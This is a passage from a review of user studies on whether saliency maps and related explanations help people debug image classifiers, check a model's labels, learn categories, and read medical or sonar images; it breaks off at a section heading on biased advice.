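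The experiment had no control group that looked at the ten photographs twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look. Asking the same question again also suggests to students that their first answer was incomplete. Still, a second look alone seems unlikely to have brought 25 of 27 students to the right answer. Colin and colleagues, who did have a separate group without maps, also found that Grad-CAM helped people predict the answers of a husky-and-wolf classifier that relied on the background.

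The conditions in the LIME experiment were favourable for a saliency map because snow covers much of the picture, everyone recognises it, and the classifier used almost nothing else.

### Would people still sell the classifier?

The LIME experiment measured whether students identified the wrong reason behind a model's answers and whether they would trust the model in the real world, two outcomes that *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) also lists separately. The students' answers to both questions improved. In later experiments, people who noticed something odd did not always act on it.

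Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people recruited through a university mailing list to act as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% had experience with machine learning. Participants saw photographs of dogs, four breeds at a time, with a network's labels and saliency maps. They rated whether the network was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

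One network was sound. Another had learned ten breeds from photographs in which each breed always had the same background, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees and bamboo for the Yorkshire terrier. The test photographs had these backgrounds too. The mean ratings depended heavily on the attribution method:

| Maps | Sound network | Network that learned the backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
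| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people failed to identify defective networks from the maps and relied mainly on the predicted labels. Their results for the other faults they tested fit this conclusion. For a network trained on random labels, for example, the median rating was 1 or 2, and participants overwhelmingly gave the wrong predicted labels as their reason.

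The conclusion seems too negative about two of the three methods when the network had learned the backgrounds. People rated this network 1.8 points lower than the sound one with SmoothGrad and 1.5 points lower with the plain gradient. Most participants said that the maps had not highlighted the part of the image they expected. They probably learned little about the fault from the labels, because a network that has learned the backgrounds can correctly label test photographs with those backgrounds. With Integrated Gradients, people rated the faulty network slightly higher than the sound one, so the choice of map clearly affected their judgement.

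However, every participant saw maps, and someone without them might also have become suspicious after noticing that every Great Pyrenees stood in snow. Ratings of this network also varied widely, and some people would still have recommended it. Adebayo and colleagues add that people may rely less on labels when they can't judge the images themselves, as most people can't judge X-rays.

The experiment by Im and colleagues, introduced in the previous section, suggests that even an ideal map may not lead to better decisions. In one task, participants chose between two networks that were supposed to detect trains and buses. One of the networks had learned from mislabelled data, in which the "trains and buses" were really cars, vans and trucks. Participants saw 32 examples with each network's answer and confidence, then made their choice for 12 new images.

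Some participants saw artificial maps that strongly hint at the answer, which Im and colleagues call "oracle" explanations. They chose correctly 75.6% of the time when the maps accompanied both the examples and the test images, and 72.2% when the maps accompanied only the examples. People without explanations chose correctly 67.8% of the time. Neither difference was significant, but each group had only about six people.

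The oracle did seem to help people describe the fault. Of those who saw it, 41.7% mentioned that one network reacted to cars, compared with 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM and 16.7% of those without maps. Given the group sizes, these are probably 5 of 12 people, 3 of 24 and 1 of 6. Im and colleagues suggest that other participants had also noticed the cars but didn't think they mattered much. The fault was wrong labelling rather than a spurious cue, and they say spurious cues still need testing.

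### Captions and borders

In another group of experiments, people knew the possible cue and had to judge whether the network used it. Kim and colleagues trained networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photographs with a caption written at the bottom. In one version of the training set, the caption always named the right class, and in another it was a random word. They then tested each network on photographs without captions. If its accuracy stayed high, it must have relied on the picture. For cabs, every network relied more on the picture than on the caption, even when the captions in training had always been right.

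Fifty crowd workers then tried to determine this from saliency maps. Each worker judged one network in six tasks, one for each pairing of the three classes with the two saliency methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task, they saw four photographs with their maps and rated the importance of the picture and of the caption on ten-point scales.

Workers who saw the maps identified the more important of the two cues only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one attribution method conveyed the right answer, the other did not, so a user would need to know in advance which method to trust.

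Students in the snow study had to notice one cue, whereas these workers had to compare two. If a map marks both the cab and the letters, the viewer has to estimate which region contributed more in total. Small, sharp letters may stand out more than a large car with colour spread thinly over it, but Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, asked crowd workers an easier question. They trained two networks on ImageNet photographs, one of them to use a thick black border around the image. The workers, 25 for each explanation method, knew about the border. They looked at explanations for bordered images and answered yes or no when asked whether the border had affected the prediction.

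| Explanation | Said yes when the border mattered | Said no when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Concept relevance propagation | 89.1% | 72.6% |

Achtibat and colleagues' concept relevance propagation (CRP) extends LRP, the method from the cat-and-horse experiment. CRP passes the class's score back through one feature map at a time, so the viewer gets a separate heatmap for each feature instead of one for the whole network. Each heatmap appears next to images in which the same feature contributed most to the network's predictions. A person who sees several images with black borders side by side can tell what the heatmap means. People did significantly better with CRP than with any of the four ordinary attribution methods in the study. The study had no group without explanations, but the images had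 a border in every case, so they could not by themselves have shown which network used it.

Grad-CAM users noticed three quarters of the cases in which the border mattered, but they raised a false alarm in 47.4% of the cases in which it did not. If 10 out of 100 networks used the border, an engineer with Grad-CAM would, at these rates, flag 7 or 8 of the faulty networks and about 43 of the 90 sound ones, so only about 15% of the flagged networks would be faulty. With CRP, the engineer would flag 9 faulty networks and 25 sound ones, so 27% of the flagged networks would be faulty.

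The maps themselves may cause many of these false alarms. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, pasted a hospital tag into images and compared each saliency map with an ideal map that marked only the tag. They rated visual similarity on a scale where identical images score 1 and unrelated ones close to 0. For a network that estimated the maturity of a child's bones from a hand X-ray, SmoothGrad maps scored 0.66 when the network relied on the tag and still scored 0.53 when it did not. For a network that recognised dog breeds, the scores were 0.76 and 0.73. Someone looking at one of these dog maps has little chance of telling whether the network uses the tag.

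People did not seem to realise when a map was uninformative. In the border experiment, users of Integrated Gradients were the most confident, at about 77%, although they scored close to chance. Achtibat and colleagues report that participants also rated the detailed maps from Integrated Gradients and LRP as the clearest and CRP as the least clear.

### Cues that nobody suspects

An engineer who receives a trained network usually doesn't know whether it has a fault or what the fault might be. Adebayo and colleagues studied this situation in 2022 with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They told a randomly chosen group which spurious cues the network might be using and didn't warn the others. Participants then rated dog-breed classifiers, again from 1 to 5.

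Some participants saw only the predictions. Others also saw SmoothGrad maps, Kim and colleagues' concept scores, or the training images with the greatest estimated influence on a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
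| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led people to reject the faulty network when they had not been warned. Among people who had been warned, only those who saw concept scores rejected it, giving it a median rating of 2.

The maps did have some effect, though. People who had neither a map nor a warning rated the faulty network as highly as the sound one. Those with SmoothGrad maps and no warning gave the sound network a median rating of 4 and the faulty one a 3, significantly lower than the faulty network's rating from the group without explanations. A 3 meant undecided, but an undecided tester might look further before recommending the network. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to show how many would have done so.

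Knowing the cue in advance makes the task easier in several ways. A person who suspects the hospital tag can pick out X-rays that have one and compute maps for the diagnosis that goes with it. Someone without a suspicion looks at whatever images come up. If one X-ray in 100 has a tag, the chance that none of 50 randomly chosen X-rays has one is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61.$$

Even if someone sees a tagged X-ray, they still have to notice that the saliency map highlights the tag and treat this as evidence that the classifier relies on it. But maps often highlight tags that the classifier ignores.

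Saliency maps may not help at all when the image lacks the cue. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognise sheep by a red patch added to training images. It then mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow. A Grad-CAM map of this image couldn't show why, because the patch wasn't there. The researchers found the reason by tracing the prediction back to the most influential training image and mapping which of its pixels mattered. They did not test whether other people could find the fault this way.

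Researchers disagree somewhat about how much information the explanations contain about unknown cues. Adebayo and colleagues compared explanations from faulty and sound networks on images without the cue and concluded that the explanations did not reliably reveal the fault. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different automatic measure, also based on comparing the two kinds of network, and argues that some explanations may be effective. Both methods require a sound version of the network, which an engineer looking for an unknown fault doesn't normally have.

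Some cues are hard to see on a map even for people who know about them. When Adebayo and colleagues blurred the backgrounds of one class in the training images, the network learned to rely on the blur. SmoothGrad maps for the hand X-rays had a similarity of 0.20 to the ideal map, compared with 0.66 when the cue was the tag. Even if a map marked the background, a viewer would have to guess that the blur was the reason it mattered.

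Once someone suspects a particular cue, there is a more direct test that needs no map. Adebayo and colleagues used it to make sure that their faulty networks really were faulty. They took images that the network had not assigned to the class $c$ that goes with the cue, added the cue, and computed the share that the network now assigned to $c$:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x \text{ with cue}) = c \;\big|\; f(x) \neq c\big)$$

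Here $f(x)$ is the network's label for image $x$. If adding the tag changed the label of 90 out of 100 X-rays to $c$, the score would be 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a network faulty if its score was above 0.85, and sound if its scores were below 0.1 for every cue and class. Kim and colleagues removed the captions instead of adding a cue, and measured the accuracy.

This test gives a number that needs little interpretation, whereas people with Grad-CAM maps were wrong about the border more than a third of the time. If a suspected cue is easy to add or remove, an engineer would do better to run the test than to study maps. Maps would be more valuable if they helped people find cues that nobody had thought of, but the evidence from experiments with people is weakest on whether they do.

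### Practitioners looking for bugs

Practitioners who debug classifiers rarely make a decision from four images and their maps. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, first interviewed practitioners and found that they tend to form a hypothesis from one image and then check it against others. Some wanted statistics that would speed this up, such as how often the network focuses on a cactus when it predicts "gila woodpecker".

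Balayn and colleagues built an interactive tool around these habits. Besides saliency maps, it offers written summaries of what the network uses across many images, comparisons between classes, and a way to check what the network predicts with or without a given concept. A user who sees a cactus highlighted in one woodpecker photograph can immediately check whether cacti are highlighted in the others. This could help users notice the kind of general patterns that participants in Im and colleagues' study often missed.

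Eighteen machine-learning practitioners used the tool to examine a bird species classifier, and two thirds of them identified bugs. They combined several kinds of explanation, each in their own order. Some misread the explanations, and confirmation bias led them to the wrong bugs. Since everyone had the full tool, the study can't show how many would have succeeded with only the photographs and the classifier's errors, or how much the saliency maps contributed.

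More recent studies have moved towards concept explanations. In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the husky-and-wolf task in the format of Colin and colleagues, as part of an evaluation with 465 participants. People without explanations correctly predicted between 65.7% and 70.3% of the classifier's answers in the three sessions. People given explanations from ACE, an established concept method, did about as well, with a Utility score of 1.01. Those given explanations from the paper's new method, also called VisionLogic, did significantly better than those given ACE's. Participants only had to predict the classifier's answers, not decide whether it was fit for use.

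In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants review the concepts a network has learned and mark those it should not use, such as image patches that miss the object. For one of the two models, the researchers added some possibly spurious concepts to the list. The instructions explain shortcut learning with the example of wolves in snow, so participants start out knowing that some concepts may be wrong and that the background is a good place to look.

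## Do saliency maps help ordinary people classify images with a model's help?

Most people who use an image classifier want to know what is in the picture, such as a dog's breed, and they treat the network's answer as advice. In two large experiments where people classified images with such advice, adding a saliency map usually made little difference, and on dog breeds one kind of map led to worse decisions. Maps have been more useful for teaching people to identify butterflies, birds or retinal diseases by themselves.

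### Accepting or rejecting a label

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, asked 320 people without special training to check labels assigned by ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. About half of them judged photographs from ImageNet, and the rest judged photographs from Stanford Dogs, which covers 120 breeds. For each photograph, participants saw the network's label and confidence score and said whether the label was right.

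Each participant used one of five displays throughout. One group saw only the confidence score, and the other four groups saw something in addition:

- a Grad-CAM map;
- a map from extremal perturbation, a method that searches for the small set of pixels that gives the label the highest score;
- a map of the object that stands out most in the photograph, which a separate program drew without any information about the classifier;
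- the photograph's three nearest neighbours among the training images of the predicted class.

The object map is a control, like the unrelated maps in Colin and colleagues' experiments. Before every question, all participants, including the confidence-only group, read a short definition of the label and saw three random training images of that class. Someone checking the label "lorikeet" therefore knew roughly what a lorikeet looks like.

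Each person answered five practice questions with feedback, then 40 more. Ten of the 40 were easy attention checks, and Nguyen and colleagues excluded anyone who failed too many. This left 30 to 35 people per display for each collection, with 30 answers from each person.

Each collection supplied 450 test images. The network had labelled 150 correctly and 150 incorrectly. The other 150 were adversarial images, whose pixels an algorithm had changed slightly to make the network mislabel them. Participants did not know that some images were adversarial.

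| Display | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people did about equally well with each of the three kinds of heatmap, and those shown Grad-CAM scored only 0.2 points higher than those shown the confidence score alone. People shown nearest neighbours did significantly better than those shown Grad-CAM or the object map. They also scored 3.6 points higher than the confidence-only group, a difference that is close to the 5% threshold for significance, judging from the published averages and spreads.

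On dog images, no explanation helped people more than the confidence score alone. People shown nearest neighbours or extremal perturbation did significantly worse than those shown only the confidence score. All five accuracy scores were also poor in absolute terms. The network was wrong on two thirds of the images, so a person who rejected every label would have scored about 67%.

### Why nearest neighbours also came first on dogs

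Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how people would do on photographs in their natural proportions, without adversarial images. This reversed the order on dogs, where people would score 82.9% with nearest neighbours and 76.5% with confidence scores only.

Nguyen and colleagues had deliberately included many difficult cases in the test, using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard unaltered photographs. The confidence score is helpful on easy photographs, where the network is either right with at least 80% confidence or wrong with less than 30%. It is misleading on hard ones, where the network is right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. Medium photographs have a confidence of 40% to 60%. For the natural estimate, the researchers weighted people's accuracy on each type of photograph by how common that type is in the original collection.

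Easy photographs that the network labelled correctly made up 11% of the dog test but 70.9% of the natural mix. People with nearest neighbours accepted 97.5% of these correct labels, compared with 86.7% for people with confidence scores only. This advantage of 10.8 points contributes very different amounts to the two overall scores:

$$0.11 \times 10.8 \approx 1.2 \text{ points}, \qquad 0.709 \times 10.8 \approx 7.7 \text{ points}.$$

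Nearest neighbours had the opposite effect when the network was wrong. On unaltered dog photographs with wrong labels, people rejected 41.7% of the labels when they saw only confidence scores and 33.0% when they saw nearest neighbours. The neighbours made people more willing to accept labels in general, raising the share accepted on unaltered photographs from 66.7% to 73.4%. This helps when most labels are right but does harm when most are wrong. The result on the balanced test is therefore more relevant to anyone mainly concerned with catching the network's errors.

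### People compared with the network alone

Pairing a person with a network is only worthwhile if the pair does better than the network alone. To score the network alone, Nguyen and colleagues accepted every label with a confidence above a fixed threshold and rejected the rest. With the thresholds that worked best, 55% for ImageNet and 50% for dogs, this rule was right for 80.8% of ImageNet photographs and 81.1% of dog photographs.

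By this comparison, people did better than the network on everyday objects. They scored 84.8% with confidence scores only, roughly 87% to 89% with the three kinds of heatmap, and about 89% with nearest neighbours. On dogs, only people shown nearest neighbours did better than the network. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people can correct the network on everyday objects because they know what these look like, but few know enough about dog breeds to correct it there.

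However, the comparison favours the people, because the scores cover different photographs. People's scores leave out photographs with a confidence between 30% and 40% or between 60% and 80%, about a fifth of each collection, while the network's score includes them. On the dog photographs that remain, the threshold rule is right about every easy one, which make up 74.1% of the total, and wrong about every hard one. Its published scores at other thresholds imply that it is right about 54% of the medium ones, which make up 20.2%. Its accuracy on the same photographs as the people would then be

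$$0.741 + 0.54 \times 0.202 \approx 0.85.$$

The same calculation also gives about 85% for ImageNet. If this estimate is right, no display helped people do better than the network on dogs. On ImageNet, people with only a confidence score would have equalled the network, and those shown nearest neighbours or the best heatmap would have beaten it by about 4 points.

The gain from heatmaps came from photographs that the network had labelled correctly. Averaged over easy, medium and hard ImageNet photographs, people with Grad-CAM heatmaps accepted 89.1% of the correct labels, compared with 85.6% for people with only confidence scores. The heatmaps did not help people find errors, as those who had them rejected 59.4% of the wrong labels, compared with 60.8% for the confidence-only group. Some of the gain may not come from explanation, because people with the object map also did better than the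 confidence-only group on the natural mix.

### Why examples helped with objects and misled people about dogs

One adversarial image shows a bee-eater, a colourful bird, that the network labelled "lorikeet". A Grad-CAM map marks the bird, as it would if the label were right. The nearest neighbours are lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacks, so a viewer can see that the label is wrong. On adversarial ImageNet images, people shown nearest neighbours correctly rejected 75.1% of the labels, about 4 percentage points more than people shown only confidence scores.

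Nearest neighbours also helped people confirm correct labels that the network had given with low confidence. In one photograph, leaves or other objects partly hid a group of African hunting dogs, and only people who saw close-up examples of the species recognised the dogs. The advantage disappeared on medium photographs. Nguyen and colleagues found that about 63% of the medium photographs that people with nearest neighbours got wrong had debatable official labels.

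Nearest examples can mislead people when two dog breeds look alike. If the network mistakes a Gordon setter for a mountain dog, the nearest mountain dogs may look almost the same as the setter to someone who knows neither breed, so they seem to confirm the wrong label. Heatmaps have a similar weakness, because they often mark a large part of the dog's body without showing which detail matters. On adversarial dog images, people did best with the confidence score alone. Later methods also mark which parts of the examples match the input, which might make small differences easier to find.

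Researchers cannot easily tell in advance which heatmaps will help, because how well a heatmap covered the object barely predicted whether people judged the image correctly.

Experts who knew how the explanations work did worse with Grad-CAM than with nearest neighbours, as lay people had. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision. The five who used Grad-CAM made the right decision 68.0% of the time, and the six who used nearest neighbours did so 76.7% of the time. The groups were tiny, but Grad-CAM probably wasn't better than examples for these experts. The experiment can't show whether it helped them at all, because no expert worked with the confidence score alone.

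### Guessing a person's age

Participants in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment could only accept or reject the network's answer, but Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, let people use the advice as they liked. They recruited 1,058 crowd workers to guess ages from photographs of faces. Both people and networks can do this fairly well, but they often disagree. The network had been closer to the true age than earlier human guesses for half of the photographs, and further away for the other half.

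Some participants guessed without help, some saw the network's estimate, and others saw the estimate with a saliency map. All estimates came from the same network, but there were three kinds of map. Real maps, made with Integrated Gradients, mostly marked the eyes, wrinkles, mouth and nose. Misleading maps came from a second network, which Chu and colleagues had trained on photographs whose background brightness depended on the person's age. They often marked the background as well as the face. Random maps marked an arbitrary area near the edge of the photograph.

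| What participants saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Estimate | 8.4 |
| Estimate and real map | 8.0 |
| Estimate and misleading map | 8.5 |
| Estimate and random map | 8.7 |

The network's estimate clearly helped. Adding a map did not improve guesses significantly, and the three kinds of map did not differ significantly from each other. With about 83 people and 830 guesses per condition, the experiment had a 93% chance of detecting a difference of one year. It could easily have missed a difference of 0.4 years, which is the gap between the estimate alone and the estimate with a real map.

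Two simpler changes to the display did as well as the real maps. In one, the researchers introduced the network as a fallible teammate called Pat and put a picture of a robot next to each estimate. In the other, they showed the range of the network's three most likely ages. The average error was 8.0 years with each change, not significantly different from the error with the plain estimate. But the robot picture contains no information about the network, so the small advantage of the real maps may not come from their content.

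Misleading or random maps did not make people distrust the estimates much. People who saw them guessed ages about half a year further from the network's estimate than people who saw no map, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants rated the real maps 5.4 out of 7 for how understandable and reasonable they were, and the random ones 4.7. One participant noticed that the random maps missed the face but still followed the estimates because the ages seemed mostly right.

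This matters most when the network is wrong. Among relatively accurate guesses about photographs on which the network was far off, those made after seeing its estimate were 1.1 years further from the truth than those made without help. Real saliency maps did not reduce this extra error.

In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a review of 68 user studies of saliency maps, Müller (2024) gives a plausible reason why the maps helped so little here. People already know to look at wrinkles, but they find it hard to estimate an age from what they see, and a map doesn't help with that.

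General instruction helped a little. Chu and colleagues showed one group a set of example maps beforehand and told them that the most important regions were the area around the eyes and any lines on the face, followed by the mouth and nose. These participants then judged faces without seeing the model's estimates or maps of those faces. Their average error was 9.4 years. After adjustment for differences between participants and between photographs, this was a significant improvement of 1.2 years over people without help. Showing people maps of the individual faces without estimates had no significant effect.

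### Teaching people to classify without help

Saliency maps can also be used to teach people to classify images themselves. In the experiments with dogs and ages, participants judged images with advice from a network that could be wrong. In a teaching experiment, learners either guess what a practice image shows and then see the correct answer with a map, or study pairs of labelled images with the important regions highlighted. They later classify new images without a map or a network, so they have no prediction to over-rely on. The maps have been useful if they drew learners' attention to a feature that also appears in other images.

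Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, tested whether saliency maps help people learn to classify five species of butterfly, three kinds of retinal scan (healthy, macular edema and subretinal fluid) and three handwritten Chinese characters. Crowd workers, about 40 in each group, practised on 20 images and then took a test on 20 others. After each practice answer, everyone was told the correct class. Some groups also saw the image alternate every half second with a map of the regions that supported that class. The maps came from class activation mapping, a forerunner of Grad-CAM that weights the last feature maps by the network's final-layer weights.

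The clearest comparison is between two groups that practised on randomly chosen images:

| Material | Guessing | Correct answer only | Correct answer and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies | 20% | 65.2% | 67.3% |
| Retinal scans | 33% | 51.1% | 62.6% |
| Chinese characters | 33% | 47.1% | 58.9% |

Maps raised test scores by more than 11 percentage points for retinal scans and characters but by only 2 for butterflies. Mac Aodha and colleagues report averages without significance tests, so the butterfly result in particular could be due to chance. They point out that the scans were all aligned the same way and had no distracting backgrounds, so the maps could mark the signs of disease precisely. The butterfly photographs varied much more, and many learners still confused three similar-looking species at the end.

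The researchers also tested a program that chooses the practice images. It models how a learner gives up wrong rules, and it prefers typical images with maps that are easy to read. It measures how hard a map is to read by

$$-\frac{1}{J}\sum_j e_j \log e_j,$$

where $J$ is the number of pixels and $e_j$ is the strength of the map at pixel $j$, from 0 to 1. A map whose pixels are all either fully marked or unmarked scores 0, and a map with many intermediate values scores higher. With these practice images and their maps, learners reached 72.4% on the retinal scans and 68.3% on the butterflies.

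On the Chinese characters, however, learners taught by this program scored only 46.4%, worse than those who practised on random images with maps. The program had chosen a very unusual version of one character as the fourth example, and most learners got it wrong. They were later worse at recognising that character. When Mac Aodha and colleagues replaced the program's measure of similarity with judgements from crowd workers and rated the readability of the maps by hand, the score rose to 65.4%. The order and choice of examples can matter as much as the maps.

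### Showing the difference between two classes

An ordinary saliency map of a bird often covers most of the bird, including the features it shares with similar species, but a learner needs to see the features that differ. Wang and Vasconcelos (2023), in *A Generalized Explanation Framework for Visualization of Deep Learning Model Predictions*, combine the maps for two species with a confidence score to mark regions that are evidence for one species and against the other. They call this a counterfactual explanation because it shows what would have to be different for the bird to belong to the other species.

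In one study, participants learned to distinguish two kinds of warbler that cannot be told apart by colour alone. In a first test, all participants answered "Don't know" to every question. One group then studied ten pairs of birds with everything outside the marked regions darkened, and averaged 95% on a test of 20 birds without any marks. Those who studied the same pairs fully lit averaged 77%, and those who saw randomly chosen regions averaged 60%.

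The comparison with fully lit pairs matters most, because it measures the gain over ordinary examples, which was 18 points. Learners shown random regions may have done badly simply because they could not see the useful parts of the bird. Wang and Vasconcelos do not give the number of learners or a significance test for this experiment, so it is hard to say how reliable the 18-point gain is.

An earlier experiment, in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019), found only weak evidence that a similar lesson helps. Learners who misidentified a bird saw which region distinguished the two species. They later scored 78.8%, compared with 74.3% for learners who had seen Grad-CAM maps and 71.1% for those who had seen no explanation. The researchers could claim an advantage over no explanation with only 87% confidence, and over Grad-CAM with 51%. Wang and Vasconcelos overstate this result when they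 describe these lessons as much more effective than just telling learners whether they were right. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) reports that learners do better when the highlighted regions show the same part of both birds, such as the head.

### Changing the picture instead of marking it

More recent teaching experiments alter the images themselves. *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion* (Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to turn a photograph of one class into a nearly identical one of another. In one pair, a monarch butterfly becomes a viceroy and a dark line appears across its wing, where a heatmap would only have marked the wing. Beginners who studied such pairs became significantly better at telling the classes apart than beginners who studied unpaired photographs.

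In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2025) make practice images easier by changing the pixels to raise a network's logit for the correct class, which is the reverse of an adversarial attack. They use a network trained to resist such attacks, because its logits match human perception better and people can see the changes it produces. For example, the wing spots on one species of moth grow larger. Practice starts with easy, strongly enhanced images and moves towards harder, less altered ones.

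Talbot and colleagues tested this on moths, skin lesions and microscope images of colon tissue. On new, unaltered images, learners taught this way beat guessing by a margin 33% to 72% larger than learners who had practised on ordinary images in random order. For example, guessing among four species of moth gives 25% accuracy, so if ordinary practice brought learners to 50%, a 40% larger margin would bring them to 60%. Practice also took 20% to 23% less time for the same number of images. They did not compare their method with saliency maps, so it remains open whether altered images teach better than marked ones.

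## Do saliency maps help doctors and other trained image readers?

Unlike most people in the dog-breed experiment, trained readers can check a highlighted region against their own knowledge of what disease looks like. In most experiments with professionals, however, the model's advice made the main difference, and adding a saliency map had little or no further effect. There are few such experiments; only six of the 68 user studies that Müller reviewed had experts work on images from their own field.

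### Grading diabetic retinopathy

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes. Doctors grade it from photographs of the back of the eye, on a five-level scale from no retinopathy to proliferative retinopathy, in which abnormal new vessels grow. In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019) had ten ophthalmologists grade 1,796 photographs from 1,612 people with diabetes. Five were general ophthalmologists, four were retina specialists and one was still training in the field.

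The doctors read photographs in three conditions: with no help, with a bar chart of the model's support for each grade, and with both the chart and an Integrated Gradients heatmap. Comparing the first two conditions shows the effect of the chart, and comparing the last two shows what the heatmap adds.

| Condition | Moderate or worse disease found | Other photographs correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
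| No help | 79.4% | 96.6% |
| Grades | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Grades and heatmap | 88.7% | 95.5% |

Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs show moderate or worse disease. At these rates, doctors without help would find 79 of the 100 and raise false alarms on 31 of the other 900. With grades alone, they would find 87 or 88 and raise 35 false alarms. With grades and heatmaps, they would find 89 and raise 40 or 41 false alarms. Adding heatmaps would therefore lead to about one more detected case and about five more false alarms, although the confidence intervals for grades alone and grades with heatmaps overlap on both measures.

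Grades and heatmaps together made doctors more accurate on patients with retinopathy but significantly less accurate on patients without it (p = 0.006). Müller concludes that the maps led even experts to see problems in normal images. The grades could have caused this, but on their own they had raised accuracy overall, so the heatmaps are the more likely cause. Integrated Gradients divides a score among the pixels whether or not the image contains a lesion, so a healthy retina can have coloured spots that a doctor may mistake for early damage.

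The heatmaps may have helped doctors grade diseased eyes. Taly, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in another summary of the same experiment, give results for nine doctors and 1,804 photographs. On eyes with retinopathy, the doctors chose exactly the right grade 47.5% of the time without help, 56.9% with the model's grades, and 61.5% with both grades and heatmaps. The model alone scored 57.5%. Each of the doctors' averages has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so the 4.6-point gain from adding heatmaps is uncertain.

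According to both summaries, heatmaps did not improve the grades in most cases. Taly and colleagues list three exceptions: poor photographs, diseased eyes for which the model's predictions were uncertain, and proliferative cases with signs that doctors often miss, such as scars from earlier laser treatment. These exceptions are plausible because in each a doctor might overlook something that the heatmap would highlight.

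The evidence is less clear on which doctors benefited most. Sayres and colleagues report that retina specialists who had the model's help did better than either the model alone or unaided readers. Taly and colleagues report the same for fellows and trainees. With ten readers in total, neither finding is strong evidence.

### Separating the map from the advice

In the study by Sayres and colleagues, grades and heatmaps together raised detection from 79.4% to 88.7%, but the grades alone accounted for 8.1 of the 9.3 points. Without the grades-only condition, the whole gain would have looked like a success for explanations. Many studies lack such a condition. Müller had to exclude three publications because they compared unaided readers with readers who had both the model's advice and a map. Unfortunately, these were studies of target detection, where readers have to find something in the image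 and a map perhaps has its best chance of helping.

Two other medical experiments measured all three steps. In one, by Jin and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons graded tumours called gliomas on 25 brain MRI scans. They judged the scans first without help, then with the model's prediction, and then with a SmoothGrad map as well. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, lists this as one of only eight studies (15.7% of its total) with a low risk of bias.

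In the other study, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten sonographers to estimate gestational age from ultrasound images. The explanations were prototypes rather than saliency maps, but the design separates advice from explanation in the same way.

| Task | No help | Model's answer | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact grade of eyes with retinopathy | 47.5% | 56.9% | 61.5% |
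| Grade of brain tumours | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Stage of pregnancy, average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |

For tumours and pregnancies, the change at the last step was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons gave 875 judgements in each condition, so a gain of 0.8 percentage points is about seven judgements. They had also seen each scan twice before the map appeared, and a third look alone may have produced that gain. According to Müller, they were no more accurate with maps than the model was.

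The average improved with all three explanations, so they may have a small benefit that these experiments could not detect. Explanations can also help some people and hinder others, which an average does not show. Nicolson and colleagues found that some sonographers made worse estimates with explanations than without them.

Jungmann and colleagues (2023) tested whether saliency maps alone help radiologists judge suspicious findings in breast images. Müller reports that maps alone did not raise the radiologists' diagnostic accuracy, but maps shown with the model's predictions and confidence scores did. The improvement may therefore have come entirely from the predictions and scores.

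The same pattern appears outside medicine. In *AI Explainability and Acceptance*, Richard, Habonneau and colleagues (2024) tested naval operators who hunt for mines by classifying seabed objects in sonar images. The operators worked with different levels of help, ranging from none to a network's classification and a heatmap. Heatmaps did not improve their classifications and made them slower, though half of the operators saw some use in them. A closely related paper, *A Deep SAS ATR explainability framework assessment*, reports the same outcome on measures that included correct classifications and false alarms.

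### Deliberately biased advice

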